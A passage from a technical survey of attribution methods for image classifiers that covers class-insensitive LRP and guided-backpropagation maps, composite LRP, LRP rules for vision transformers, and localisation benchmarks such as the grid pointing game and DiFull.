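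Shared evidence is unlikely to explain scores near 1, because a random ImageNet class seldom depends on exactly the same features as the correct one, and the gradient-based maps did change between classes. The lower scores of the gradient-based maps do not prove that those maps are faithful.

In a second test, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random vectors, propagated them back through the network, and measured how closely the results pointed in the same direction at each lower layer. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. Because the random vectors don't correspond to any class, any alignment must come from the backward pass rather than from evidence shared between classes.

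The experiment used five random vectors per image, or 1,000 in total. Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Under the z+ rule, the median cosine similarity was above 0.999999 even for the six-layer network.

In convolutional layers, the similarity was computed separately at each position. A value of 0.99 therefore does not mean that two whole maps match, because the balance between positions could still differ. The random-logit test compares whole maps, so it can detect such differences.

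The theorem does not cover the alpha-beta rule when β is above zero, because the matrices then contain negative entries. The common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 converged anyway. With α = 5 and β = 4, the maps kept more information about the class on VGG-16 but were noisier, and ResNet-50 still showed considerable convergence.

PatternNet, another modified backpropagation method, also collapses, even though its matrices contain negative entries. In the backward pass, it replaces each unit's weights with a direction estimated from data, meant to separate the signal in the unit's input from the noise. Sixt and colleagues show that the formula for this direction resembles one step of power iteration, a procedure that finds the direction a matrix stretches most. The estimated directions are therefore similar, and multiplying them across many layers amplifies the direction they share.

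Methods that use the true gradient, such as SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, do not have this problem. Neither do LIME and other methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Why DeepLIFT keeps the class

DeepLIFT separates positive from negative contributions, as the alpha-beta rule does, but it doesn't collapse. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The user picks a reference input, such as a blank image, and the method assigns each input a contribution to the difference between the output t and its value on the reference, t⁰. The contributions add up to t − t⁰.

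DeepLIFT passes contributions through the layers by giving each unit a multiplier, which is the unit's contribution to the output divided by its own difference from the reference. Multipliers combine from layer to layer by the same chain rule as gradients, but they avoid some of the sudden jumps that gradients make because they describe the whole step from the reference to the actual input.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a ReLU unit that has a bias of −10. When its input rises just above 10, gradient times input suddenly assigns about 10 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output is still almost zero. DeepLIFT's score for the input instead grows smoothly from zero.

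Sixt and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's resistance to collapse to how it handles signs in linear layers. When relevance passes through a negative weight, negative relevance becomes positive and positive relevance becomes negative. In the cat and dog network, a brighter flank weakens the muzzle feature, and the muzzle counts against "cat", so the flank supports "cat" by this route. With a blank reference, DeepLIFT gives the flank one point for this support, as LRP-0 does. The z+ rule gives the flank no points for it, because the muzzle receives no relevance for "cat".

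To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues built a version of DeepLIFT that keeps the streams of positive and negative relevance separate. It uses only positive weights for positive relevance and only negative weights for negative relevance. The positive stream is then a chain of non-negative matrices, so it converges. The negative stream converges too, because the product of any two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The altered method converged as predicted and was among the fastest to do so. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated methods, because only one part of the method changed.

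### Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet redraw the picture

Guided backpropagation and Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network (DeconvNet) also give nearly the same map for every class, but for a different reason. At each ReLU, the gradient blocks the backward signal if the unit was inactive in the forward run. DeconvNet instead blocks the signal if it is negative, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. Blocking signals by their sign makes the backward pass nonlinear, so it is no longer a product of fixed matrices and the rank-1 theorem doesn't apply.

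Nie and colleagues analysed a small network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense layer that gives the logits. For an image patch y and a class k, guided backpropagation adds up

Σ_i max(V_ik, 0) · w_i, over the filters i for which w_i · y is positive.

Here w_i holds the weights of filter i, and V_ik is the weight that connects it to class k. A filter is active only if it points at least partly in the direction of the patch. Adding many active filters with positive weights cancels their components perpendicular to the patch, so the sum is close to the patch. Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, the map approximates the input image for every class.

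This tendency appears even with two active filters, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a patch of (1, 0). For a class with weights of 2 and 1, the weighted sum of the filters is (3, 1), which points mostly along the patch. For a class with weights of 2 and −1, the gradient gives (1, 3), which is mostly perpendicular to the patch, but guided backpropagation sets the −1 to zero and gives (2, 2). With hundreds of filters, the remaining perpendicular parts nearly cancel. The gradient keeps the negative weights, so in a random network its map is random noise.

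This effect depends on small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that a network needs at most about a thousand different filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, to recover a patch with an error below 0.1. A fully connected network has to recover the whole image at once, and with 4,096 hidden units its guided backpropagation map was still noise. On smaller images of 64 by 64 pixels, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

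DeconvNet does not use information about which filters were active, so it produces noise in the same random network. It recovers the image once the network includes max-pooling, because the unit with the largest value in a pooling window is usually active. Pooling switches record that unit's position, so they approximate the missing ReLU mask. Mismatches between the two may explain the texture-like artefacts in DeconvNet maps.

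Trained networks filter the picture as well. Their first layer responds mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and higher layers remove much of the background, so the result looks like an outline of the object. Nie and colleagues argue that the neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer all have nearly the same guided backpropagation map, so it hardly matters how a class weights them. Their evidence for this is weak, because they show that the weights of two randomly picked neurons have similar histograms, but two neurons can have the same histogram and still assign those weights to different features.

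Their direct measurements are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two random logits and measured the distance between the maps for those logits. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two barely changed.

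### Does one mechanism explain both failures?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that the z+ rule and guided backpropagation fail for the same reason. Both remove negative terms from the backward signal, which makes it more closely resemble the layer's activations. Zheng and colleagues call this removal negative filtering. They prove that it approximately returns the input in a random network with one hidden layer, if the weights favour no direction. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a signal already aligned with one layer's activations aligns better with the input below.

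One experiment on VGG16 replaced the gradient rule with a filtering rule in more and more layers, starting from the top. The map's cosine similarity to the input image rose steadily, and it rose more with random weights than with trained ones. This explains why guided backpropagation gives every class nearly the same map, which the rank-1 theorem cannot explain.

Zheng and colleagues also claim that their theory predicts the behaviour of the z+ rule better than the rank-1 account, which they read as implying that no change to the top layers' weights can alter the map. They tested this by deleting most of those weights, for example keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer, and the maps lost much of their content. Replacing the weights with random ones left the maps largely intact.

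This is consistent with the theorem, because deleting weights can create the zero columns and right angles that its conditions exclude. In convolutional layers, the collapse is also partly local, so a signal that reaches only a few positions can still produce a different map.

In another experiment that fits both accounts, they started the backward pass from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of a layer's nonzero activations. The two maps differed when they started from a low layer, but not from a high one. A rank-1 collapse would produce the same pattern under the z+ rule, because each layer the backward pass goes through reduces the effect of the starting vector.

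### Which LRP rules ignore the class?

Whether LRP ignores the class depends on the rule. The table gives answers for the case where the user applies one rule throughout the network. Its answers for the flat, gamma and epsilon rules follow from the formulas, not from the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

| Rule | Can fractions be negative? | Does the map lose the class? |
|---|---|---|
| z+ | No | Yes, almost completely in deep networks |
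| Flat | No | Yes, after a single dense layer |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | Yes in the tests, though the theorem does not apply |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Yes | Partly on VGG-16, more on ResNet-50 |
| Gamma | Yes | Increasingly likely as γ grows and the rule approaches z+ |
| Epsilon | Yes | Not if ε is small, since the rule is then close to LRP-0 |
| LRP-0 | Yes | No |

Under the flat rule, one dense layer is enough to give every class the same map up to scale, because all the columns of the rule's matrix are identical and the matrix therefore has rank 1.

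The entry for z+ also applies to excitation backprop and to the usual form of Deep Taylor Decomposition. Arras and colleagues disputed this for Deep Taylor Decomposition in 2022. Sixt and Landgraf repeated that study and maintained the criticism, but wrote only that certain rules give maps "partially independent of the model's parameters". For convolutional networks, this is more accurate than claiming total independence, because the collapse can leave some differences between positions.

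A map that hardly depends on the class can still be useful for some tasks. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough to predict the disease and the image contains little evidence for a competing class. For tasks that need class-specific maps, developers have tried using different rules in different layers and subtracting the maps of other classes. Sixt and colleagues argue that these changes make the maps more sensitive to the class but do not remove the underlying convergence.

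## Does using different rules in different layers separate the classes?

Composite LRP uses one rule near the output, another in the middle layers and often a third near the pixels. In networks with several dense layers, it can produce visibly different maps for two animals in one photograph, whereas LRP-0 or the z+ rule alone does not. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observed that developers had adopted this practice because the maps looked better, and they set out to measure the improvement.

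### What each rule protects against

The dense layers near the output use LRP-0, or the epsilon rule with a very small ε. These layers turn features into class scores, so the contribution of a muzzle that counts against "cat" has to stay negative. Gradient shattering does little harm over two or three layers, and the epsilon rule keeps the relevance fractions bounded.

The convolutional layers use either the gamma rule or the alpha-beta rule, usually with α = 1 or 2. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and using LRP-0 in all of them would turn the map into speckled noise.

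The lowest layer or lowest few layers use either the flat rule or the bounded-input rule. The bounded-input rule lets black pixels receive relevance. The flat rule smooths out small differences between neighbouring pixels, and using it in more layers makes the map coarser.

The small network with two patches shows how the rules combine. For "cat", LRP-0 in the last layer gives fur 4 points, stripes 2 and muzzle −1. The z+ rule then splits fur's 4 points equally between the flank and the head, and passes the 2 points for stripes to the flank and the −1 for muzzle to the head. The flank ends up with 4 points and the head with 1.

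| Last layer | Layer below | Cat (flank, head) | Dog (flank, head) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | 7, −2 | −1, 5 | −0.46 |
| LRP-0 | Gamma, γ = 1 | 5, 0 | 0.33, 3.67 | 0.09 |
| LRP-0 | z+ | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.54 |
| z+ | z+ | 3.33, 1.67 | 1.6, 2.4 | 0.87 |

Combining LRP-0 with z+ keeps part of the difference between the classes and avoids the jumps in LRP-0's scores. The LRP-0 scores for "cat" jump at the point where the stripes unit switches off, but the combination gives the flank a score of 2 and the head a score of 1 on both sides of that point.

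### The tiger cat and the Bernese mountain dog

On Kohlbrenner and colleagues' photograph of the two animals, LRP-0, z+, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, a close relative of PatternNet, each marked the same areas for both classes. The composite maps changed with the class. For "tiger cat", they highlighted either the cat's fur pattern or the general area of the cat, depending on how many layers used the flat rule. They also marked evidence against the class in a separate colour.

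One version used the flat rule in all the convolutional and pooling layers, so only the dense layers could make its map depend on the class. The map was a coarse patch of colour, much like the output of class activation mapping, the method that Grad-CAM generalises.

### How much relevance falls on the object?

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used datasets in which annotators had drawn boxes around the objects, so that they could test more than a few photographs. Their inside-total relevance ratio, μ, is the positive relevance inside the target's box divided by all the positive relevance in the image. Large objects get a high μ from almost any map, so the size-weighted ratio, μ_w, is μ multiplied by the image's area divided by the box's area. If a cat's box fills a quarter of the image and receives half of the positive relevance, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. A map that spreads relevance evenly has a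 μ_w of 1.

They scored VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each with one labelled class. They also scored CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC, a dataset whose images can contain several labelled classes. They made a separate map for each labelled class in a PASCAL image, which gave about 15,000 measurements. The maps explained the true labels, even when the model predicted something else.

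These ratios are useful only if the model's evidence lies on the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the box or everything outside it with average colours and recorded how the true class's logit changed. Covering the box lowered the logit more, especially for small objects. On average, then, both models rely mainly on the object, although they may rely on the background in some photographs.

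| Method | CaffeNet μ_w | CaffeNet μ | VGG-16 μ_w | VGG-16 μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at input | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat rule at input | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
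| Alpha-beta throughout, α = 2 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| z+ throughout (α = 1) | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | not tested | 1.591 | 0.698 |
| Even map | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The published VGG-16 results have two rows labelled as using the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 in every layer, but no row for the composite with α = 2 and without the flat rule. The row with a μ_w of 1.797 is probably the missing composite, since the composite also scores higher than alpha-beta alone on CaffeNet.

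On CaffeNet, every composite version beats every other method on both measures. On VGG-16, the advantage is smaller and depends on the settings. With α = 1, composite LRP only ties with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2) on μ_w, and its μ is lower than that of guided backpropagation and even the z+ rule. Only the composite with α = 2 and the flat rule leads on both measures.

The difference between the datasets probably explains much of this. On ImageNet's single-label photographs, a map can score well just by finding the foreground. Guided backpropagation, which gives nearly the same map for every class, has the second-highest μ on VGG-16. Such a map scores worse on PASCAL images with two labelled classes, and the z+ rule has the lowest score of all the methods on PASCAL. The CaffeNet results are therefore better evidence that composite LRP separates classes. Even so, the 15,000 measurements come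 from 10,000 images, so at most about half of the images contain a second class, and the average still partly reflects how well a map finds the foreground.

### Why LRP-0 maps differ but look alike

Under LRP-0, the maps for two classes differ numerically, and the rule did not collapse in the tests by Sixt and colleagues, but Kohlbrenner and colleagues saw no separation between the cat and the dog. These findings are compatible if much of the numerical difference is noise. A similarity score such as SSIM falls both when a highlight moves from the cat to the dog and when speckle changes at random.

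The localisation scores support this explanation. LRP-0 is the best of the single LRP rules on CaffeNet and the worst on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor result on VGG-16 to gradient shattering, because that network is deeper, with 21 layers by their count compared with 13 in CaffeNet.

The composite maps support the same conclusion. They use LRP-0 only in the dense layers, and the two animals become visibly distinct. The class information must therefore still be present when relevance reaches the convolutional layers, and using LRP-0 in those layers too obscures it with speckle.

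Speckle also strongly affects μ because the ratio counts only positive relevance. Two neighbouring background pixels with scores of 5 and −5 cancel out in a blurred map, but μ counts the 5 as relevance in the wrong place.

### Coarse regions change, fine details do not

Sixt and colleagues tested composite LRP with α = 1 and α = 2 by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. On VGG-16, the maps changed, as they should, but the changes looked like local brightening and dimming of the same picture.

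In their cosine similarity test, random relevance vectors stayed different in the dense layers, which use LRP-0, and began to align in the convolutional layers, which use the alpha-beta rule. This suggests why the dense layers can make the cat brighter than the dog but cannot change which details stand out within the cat.

This objection is compatible with the localisation gains, because brightening the right region raises μ whichever pixels within it are brightest. Composite LRP can therefore help find the evidence for "tiger cat" in a picture that also contains a dog. It is much less suitable for showing whether the stripes or the ears mattered. It also does little to explain why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than "Persian cat", because the evidence for both classes lies on the same animal.

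Even the coarse separation depends on the architecture. VGG-16 has three dense layers, and the lowest has separate weights for each position in the feature maps below it. ResNet-50 averages each feature map before its only dense layer, so every position receives the same gradient vector in the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues found that composite LRP did not prevent the whole map from collapsing on this network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested only networks with several dense layers, so their gains may not carry over to this architecture.

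### Choosing beta and gamma

Increasing γ in the gamma rule gradually reduces noise but also makes the maps for different classes more alike. In the small network with LRP-0 in the last layer, the cosine similarity between the cat and dog maps is −0.46 at γ = 0, 0.09 at γ = 1 and 0.47 at γ = 10. At γ = 1,000 it is 0.54, the same as under the z+ rule.

Recent work has favoured large values of γ because they make maps more faithful. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) analyses the alpha-beta and gamma rules on ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the vision transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. The supplement to the paper's 2026 conference version adds a perturbation test on 1,000 ImageNet images. The test removes the highest-scoring parts of each image first and measures how the model's output falls. Maps became less faithful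 when β was too high or γ too low. For a photograph of a tricycle on Swin-V2-Tiny, γ = 10 was too low and γ = 1,000 was suitable.

The gamma rule is almost identical to the z+ rule at γ = 1,000, so the setting that scores best on faithfulness may produce maps that don't distinguish between classes. This perturbation test would not reveal that, because a map that marks the main object can score well even if it looks the same for every other class.

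Binder and colleagues' main result is a limit on the range of the scores that doesn't depend on the size of the network's weights, unlike the corresponding limit for the gradient. If the starting relevance is 1, the scores in an n-layer network span a range of at most 1 when β = 0, and at most 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ when β is above zero. They argue that these limits explain why LRP maps change little when the upper layers get random weights. However, a limit on the size of the scores doesn't determine their pattern, so the convergence to a rank-1 matrix is a more direct explanation for maps that keep the same pattern.

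They also measured how quickly the average map settles when averaged over altered copies of an image. On ResNet-50, they compared two average maps, each made from 50 noisy copies and scaled to equal length. The typical distance between the two maps was 2.6 times as large for the gradient as for LRP with β = 0, but only 1.1 times as large as for LRP with β = 1. LRP with β = 0, the more stable setting, is the z+ rule, so stability is also a poor guide to whether a map depends on the class.

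### New rules for transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. Its attention layers use softmax to compute weights for how strongly each token draws on every other token, then use these weights to average vectors called values. The weights are the same whichever class the user asks about, so attention alone cannot give class-specific maps, as *AttnLRP* notes (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024).

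LRP starts from the logit of one class. Its standard rules do not suit softmax, products of two activations, or layer normalisation, which rescales each token using its own mean and spread, so AttnLRP adds a rule for each of these operations.

- For softmax, an input x_i with output s_i receives x_i(R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j), where R_i is the relevance arriving at output i. A bias term absorbs the remainder.
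- When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each of the two receives half of the product's relevance.
- In layer normalisation, the rule treats the divisor as a constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged.

The ordinary linear layers use the epsilon rule in language models and the gamma rule in vision transformers, where Achtibat and colleagues found much more noise.

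Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing patches in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and calculating the area between the two curves of the model's output. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, gradient times input scored 0.80. CP-LRP, an earlier method that treats the attention weights as constants, scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule. AttnLRP scored 6.19. Most of the gain on this model came from the gamma rule, and the new attention rules added only 0.13 to CP-LRP's best score. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that tuning γ remains crucial for vision transformers. Their main experiments test faithfulness and, for language models, whether the map marks the correct answer in a text. They do not compare the maps for two classes on one image.

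Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues) proves. For example, if a network computes (a · b) · c, then c gets half of the relevance and a and b get a quarter each, but if it computes a · (b · c), then a gets half. The paper also finds that treating the attention weights as constants brings the scores closer to the effect of deleting one token at a time.

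*Playing the network backward* also treats the attention weights as constants and adapts the alpha-beta rule to ViT-B/16. The adapted rule located objects better than the transformer-specific methods in the comparison. Its localisation score fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when an ordinary gradient replaced the rule in the attention blocks.

The same paper describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels, and measures the distance between two such distributions. When the weights were randomised layer by layer, this distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their pixel maps looked alike. The paths can therefore contain information about the upper layers that the map no longer shows. However, randomising weights is a different test from switching the target class.

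Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that AttnLRP and similar methods ignore positional encoding, which represents each patch's location. In many vision transformers, the network adds a position vector to each patch's vector. If the patch contributes 3 and the position 1 to a sum with a relevance of 4, the position should get 1 of those 4 points. The earlier methods discard that point, so the map no longer sums to the logit. Their method, PA-LRP, adds it to the patch's score.

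On three sizes of DeiT, another vision transformer, PA-LRP's score for the predicted class was on average 3.97 points higher than AttnLRP's when the least relevant pixels were removed first. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, PA-LRP did worse in half of the comparisons, by at most about 1.2 points. Its maps also matched the outlines of the objects better, improving overlap by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

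These tests measure faithfulness and how well a map covers the foreground, so a map that barely changes with the class could still score well on them. PA-LRP also keeps only the positive parts of the relevance when it adds up each patch's final score. The final map therefore cannot show evidence against the target class, and that evidence is part of what distinguishes a cat map from a dog map.

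## Do the maps find the right object when an image holds several classes?

Localisation tests compare a map with the known position of the target object, but some are much easier than others for a map that ignores the class to pass.

### The pointing game and its energy version

The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced alongside excitation backprop, uses only the highest-scoring pixel of each map. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies on an object of the target class, and a method's result is its share of hits. The energy pointing game uses the whole map and measures the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's box or outline, which is the same as Kohlbrenner and colleagues' ratio μ. Suppose the target class is "cat" and the highest-scoring pixel is on the cat's ear, but 70% of the positive attribution is on the sofa and the rest is on the cat. The map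 scores a hit in the pointing game and 0.3 in the energy version.

Chance alone can produce a high score. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on 8 image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. They first used the smallest box around each object as the target. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored 0.83, but gradient times input and attention rollout each scored only 0.64. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers and does not depend on the target class.

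They then measured the energy inside the exact outlines, where a random map scores 0.18. The table compares the two tests for Grad-CAM and adds VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, energy in outline | VarGrad, energy in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
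| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM has a perfect pointing score on Swin-B, but only about half of its attribution falls on the object. None of the six methods in the outline test scored above 0.60 on any network.

How well a method does also depends heavily on the network. Grad-CAM does worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues argue that linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every position before the layer that Grad-CAM reads. In 20 images, feature strength varied about half as much between positions in EfficientViT-B2 as in Swin-B. Across all eight networks, the average rank correlation between the pointing scores was 0.35, where 1 would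 mean that every network ranks the methods identically.

Ties can inflate a pointing score too. In *Playing the network backward*, KernelSHAP has the highest pointing-game score on ViT-B/16, 0.961. KernelSHAP hides groups of similar neighbouring pixels and gives every pixel in a group the same score, so a whole group ties for the highest score. The test counts a hit if any pixel in that group lies on the object. When the researchers picked one of the tied pixels at random instead, KernelSHAP fell below a method that had scored 0.855.

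These results don't show whether the maps depend on the class, because each photograph has only one target object.

### Four pictures in one grid

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced the grid pointing game in 2021. It joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, and the user requests a map for one of the four classes. The score for the tile that contains the target is

L = positive attribution in the target's tile / positive attribution in the whole grid.

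A map with all its positive attribution in the correct tile scores 1, and an evenly spread map scores 0.25. A method that returns the same map for all four classes also averages exactly 0.25, however well it outlines the objects, because the four tiles' shares add up to 1. An average well above 0.25 therefore shows that the maps depend on the class.

Suppose the grid holds a cat, a dog, a car and a boat, and the example network adds up the features from all four tiles. The cat's tile has fur at 2 and stripes at 2. The dog's tile has fur at 2 and muzzle at 3. The car and the boat have none of these features. With the weights from before, the map for "cat" contains these amounts:

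| Tile | Adds to the cat's logit | Positive attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Fur 4, stripes 4 | 8 |
| Dog | Fur 4, muzzle −3 | 4 |
| Car | 0 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 |

The map scores only 8 / 12 = 0.67, although it shows exactly what supports "cat" in this network.

### When the wrong tile contains real evidence

The two dogs in Rao and colleagues' tiled image raise the same problem. Researchers usually try to avoid it by building grids only from photographs that the model classifies with high confidence, on the assumption that these contain little evidence for other classes. However, a photograph can contain evidence for "cat" and still be confidently labeled "dog", because confidence depends on the differences between logits. In the example, the dog's photograph alone gives logits of 7 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". If "car" and "boat" have logits of 0, softmax gives "dog" a probability above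 0.99. The fur adds 4 to both the "dog" and "cat" logits, so it doesn't affect which of the two is higher.

A map of what favours "cat" over "dog" would score 1 on this grid, because fur supports both classes equally and cancels out, while the dog's muzzle counts against "cat". The grid test therefore favours contrastive maps like this one, even when the user wants to know everything that supports "cat".

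In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) sorted each method's maps by score and averaged the maps within each band to see where the low-scoring ones went wrong. In the worst-scoring 5%, Grad-CAM and gradient times input often marked parts of other tiles that resembled the target class. Rao and colleagues think the model may well use many of these features, but the ordinary grid test can't show whether it does.

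### Cutting the connections between tiles

Normally, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, and the network pools the results from all four tiles into one logit per class. DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", instead passes each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gives each tile its own classification head. The logit for the top-left class then depends only on the top-left tile, so any attribution to another tile must be wrong. Covering the other tiles with grey would not guarantee this, because a grey patch can still affect the output through its shape and position.

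DiPart disconnects the tiles only partially. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each tile still has its own classification head. Features near the edge of a tile can therefore respond to pixels across the border. This setup is closer to a normal network than DiFull is. Most methods score about the same on both.

In both settings, the top-left and bottom-right tiles show the same class. On an ordinary grid, a map for that class should mark both tiles. In these two settings, only the top-left tile can affect the top-left logit, so a method that marks both tiles for that logit is highlighting anything that resembles the class, whether or not the model used it.

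Grad-CAM fails this test because it gives each feature map a single weight, its average gradient. In DiFull, the gradient is zero outside the top-left tile, but averaging loses this information. If a stripe detector is equally active in both cat tiles, the tiles receive equal attribution and the score is at most 0.5. LayerCAM, a variant that weights each position by its own gradient, avoids this problem.

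This failure matters less in some common networks. In an ordinary ResNet, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same at every position, so averaging it in Grad-CAM discards no information. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is an artificial setting, but suggest that the failure could matter for models that learn to rely on one fixed region of the image.

DiFull is also a weak test of class sensitivity. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class, yet it localises almost perfectly on DiFull because no backward signal can reach the disconnected tiles. Its map moves when the user switches from the top-left class to the top-right class, but only because this switches the classification head. The ordinary grid test does detect maps that ignore the class, but unlike DiFull, it cannot prove that attribution to another tile is wrong. Neither test checks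 whether a map marks the right pixels within a tile.

### Methods look more alike at the same layer

Papers often compare Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer with gradient maps at the pixels. Grad-CAM then covers only the last few layers, while the gradient method covers the entire network. To make the comparison fair, Rao and colleagues applied every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer. For the two deeper layers, they treated the earlier layers as fixed preprocessing and enlarged the map to the size of the grid.

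Their main experiments used VGG19 and ResNet152, two deep convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They built the grids from photographs that the model classified with at least 0.99 confidence, and generated 2,000 attributions per method in each of the three settings. They published the scores as box plots, so the table describes the results in words.

| Method | Grid test, pixels | Grid test, final layer | DiFull, usual layer |
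|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with z+ in the convolutional layers | High | High | Nearly perfect |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Poor | High, similar to Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Poor | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | High | Marks both tiles of the repeated class |
| Occlusion (hiding one patch at a time) | Varies between images | High | Nearly perfect |
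| RISE (hiding random parts) | Varies between images | Varies between images | Varies between images |

When applied at the input pixels, Integrated Gradients put almost as much positive attribution outside the target's tile as a uniform map would, but it matched Grad-CAM when applied at the final layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from the layer at which people normally apply it. The trend held across seven convolutional networks, and an earlier version of the study had found it on the smaller VGG11 and ResNet18.

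The pixel maps may score poorly because they contain no information about the class, or because noise hides it. To find out which, Rao and colleagues blurred the maps. On VGG19, with grids 448 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients with a blur 257 pixels wide scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring also made the two methods more likely to succeed and fail on the same grids. With a blur 129 pixels wide, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78.

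Blurring adds no class information, so the map must already have contained it. Positive and negative speckles in the wrong tiles largely cancel when a blur averages them, while the target's tile keeps a positive total. Gradient times input also improved on VGG19. Since it gives the same map as LRP-0 in such networks, the improvement supports the view that LRP-0 maps contain class information that speckle obscures.

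Blurring gradient times input did not help on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause. This step shifts each feature so that its values centre on zero. The shift can change the sign of a feature's contribution and move the rest of its effect into a bias term, which is not assigned to any pixel. Blurring also stopped helping on VGG19 when they tested a version with batch normalisation.

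### Why LRP leads on the grid

LRP was the best method overall in this comparison and the only backpropagation method that scored well at the pixel level. The main version of LRP used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.25 in the dense layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the bounded-input rule in the first layer.

This is surprising because long chains of z+ layers lose information about the class. But the grid test measures only how much attribution each tile receives, and convolutional layers partly preserve the balance of relevance between distant positions even as that information is lost. The epsilon rule in the dense layers determines how much relevance each tile gets and whether it is positive or negative. The z+ rule then carries that relevance down to the pixels without changing its sign.

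Rao and colleagues likewise conclude that LRP's score at the pixels depends largely on how well the map localises at the final layer. In the convolutional layers, LRP ignores negative contributions, so the map leaves out part of what the model computes.

Sixt and colleagues found that whole composite maps collapsed on ResNet-50, but here LRP scored well on ResNet-152. Input size may explain the difference. The last convolutional layers of a ResNet have 7 by 7 positions for a single standard-size photograph and 14 by 14 for the grid, so relevance has further to travel between tiles.

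The choice of rule matters as much as the choice of method. Rao and colleagues replaced the z+ rule with the gamma rule and tried values of γ from 0 to 0.25. With γ at 0.01 or below, the maps localised poorly, especially at the pixels. Larger values scored high, as did the z+ rule, which corresponds to an infinite γ. A larger γ raises the grid test score by removing speckle that would put positive attribution in every tile. It also makes the fine details of two classes' maps more alike, but this barely affects the score.

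LRP also depends on how the developer writes the network. Rao and colleagues modified the DiFull network so that its outputs stay exactly the same but the z+ rule gives misleading attributions. They added a layer with two extra neurons, one containing the sum of all activations from the disconnected tiles and the other containing minus that sum. Both feed the next layer with equal weight, so they cancel.

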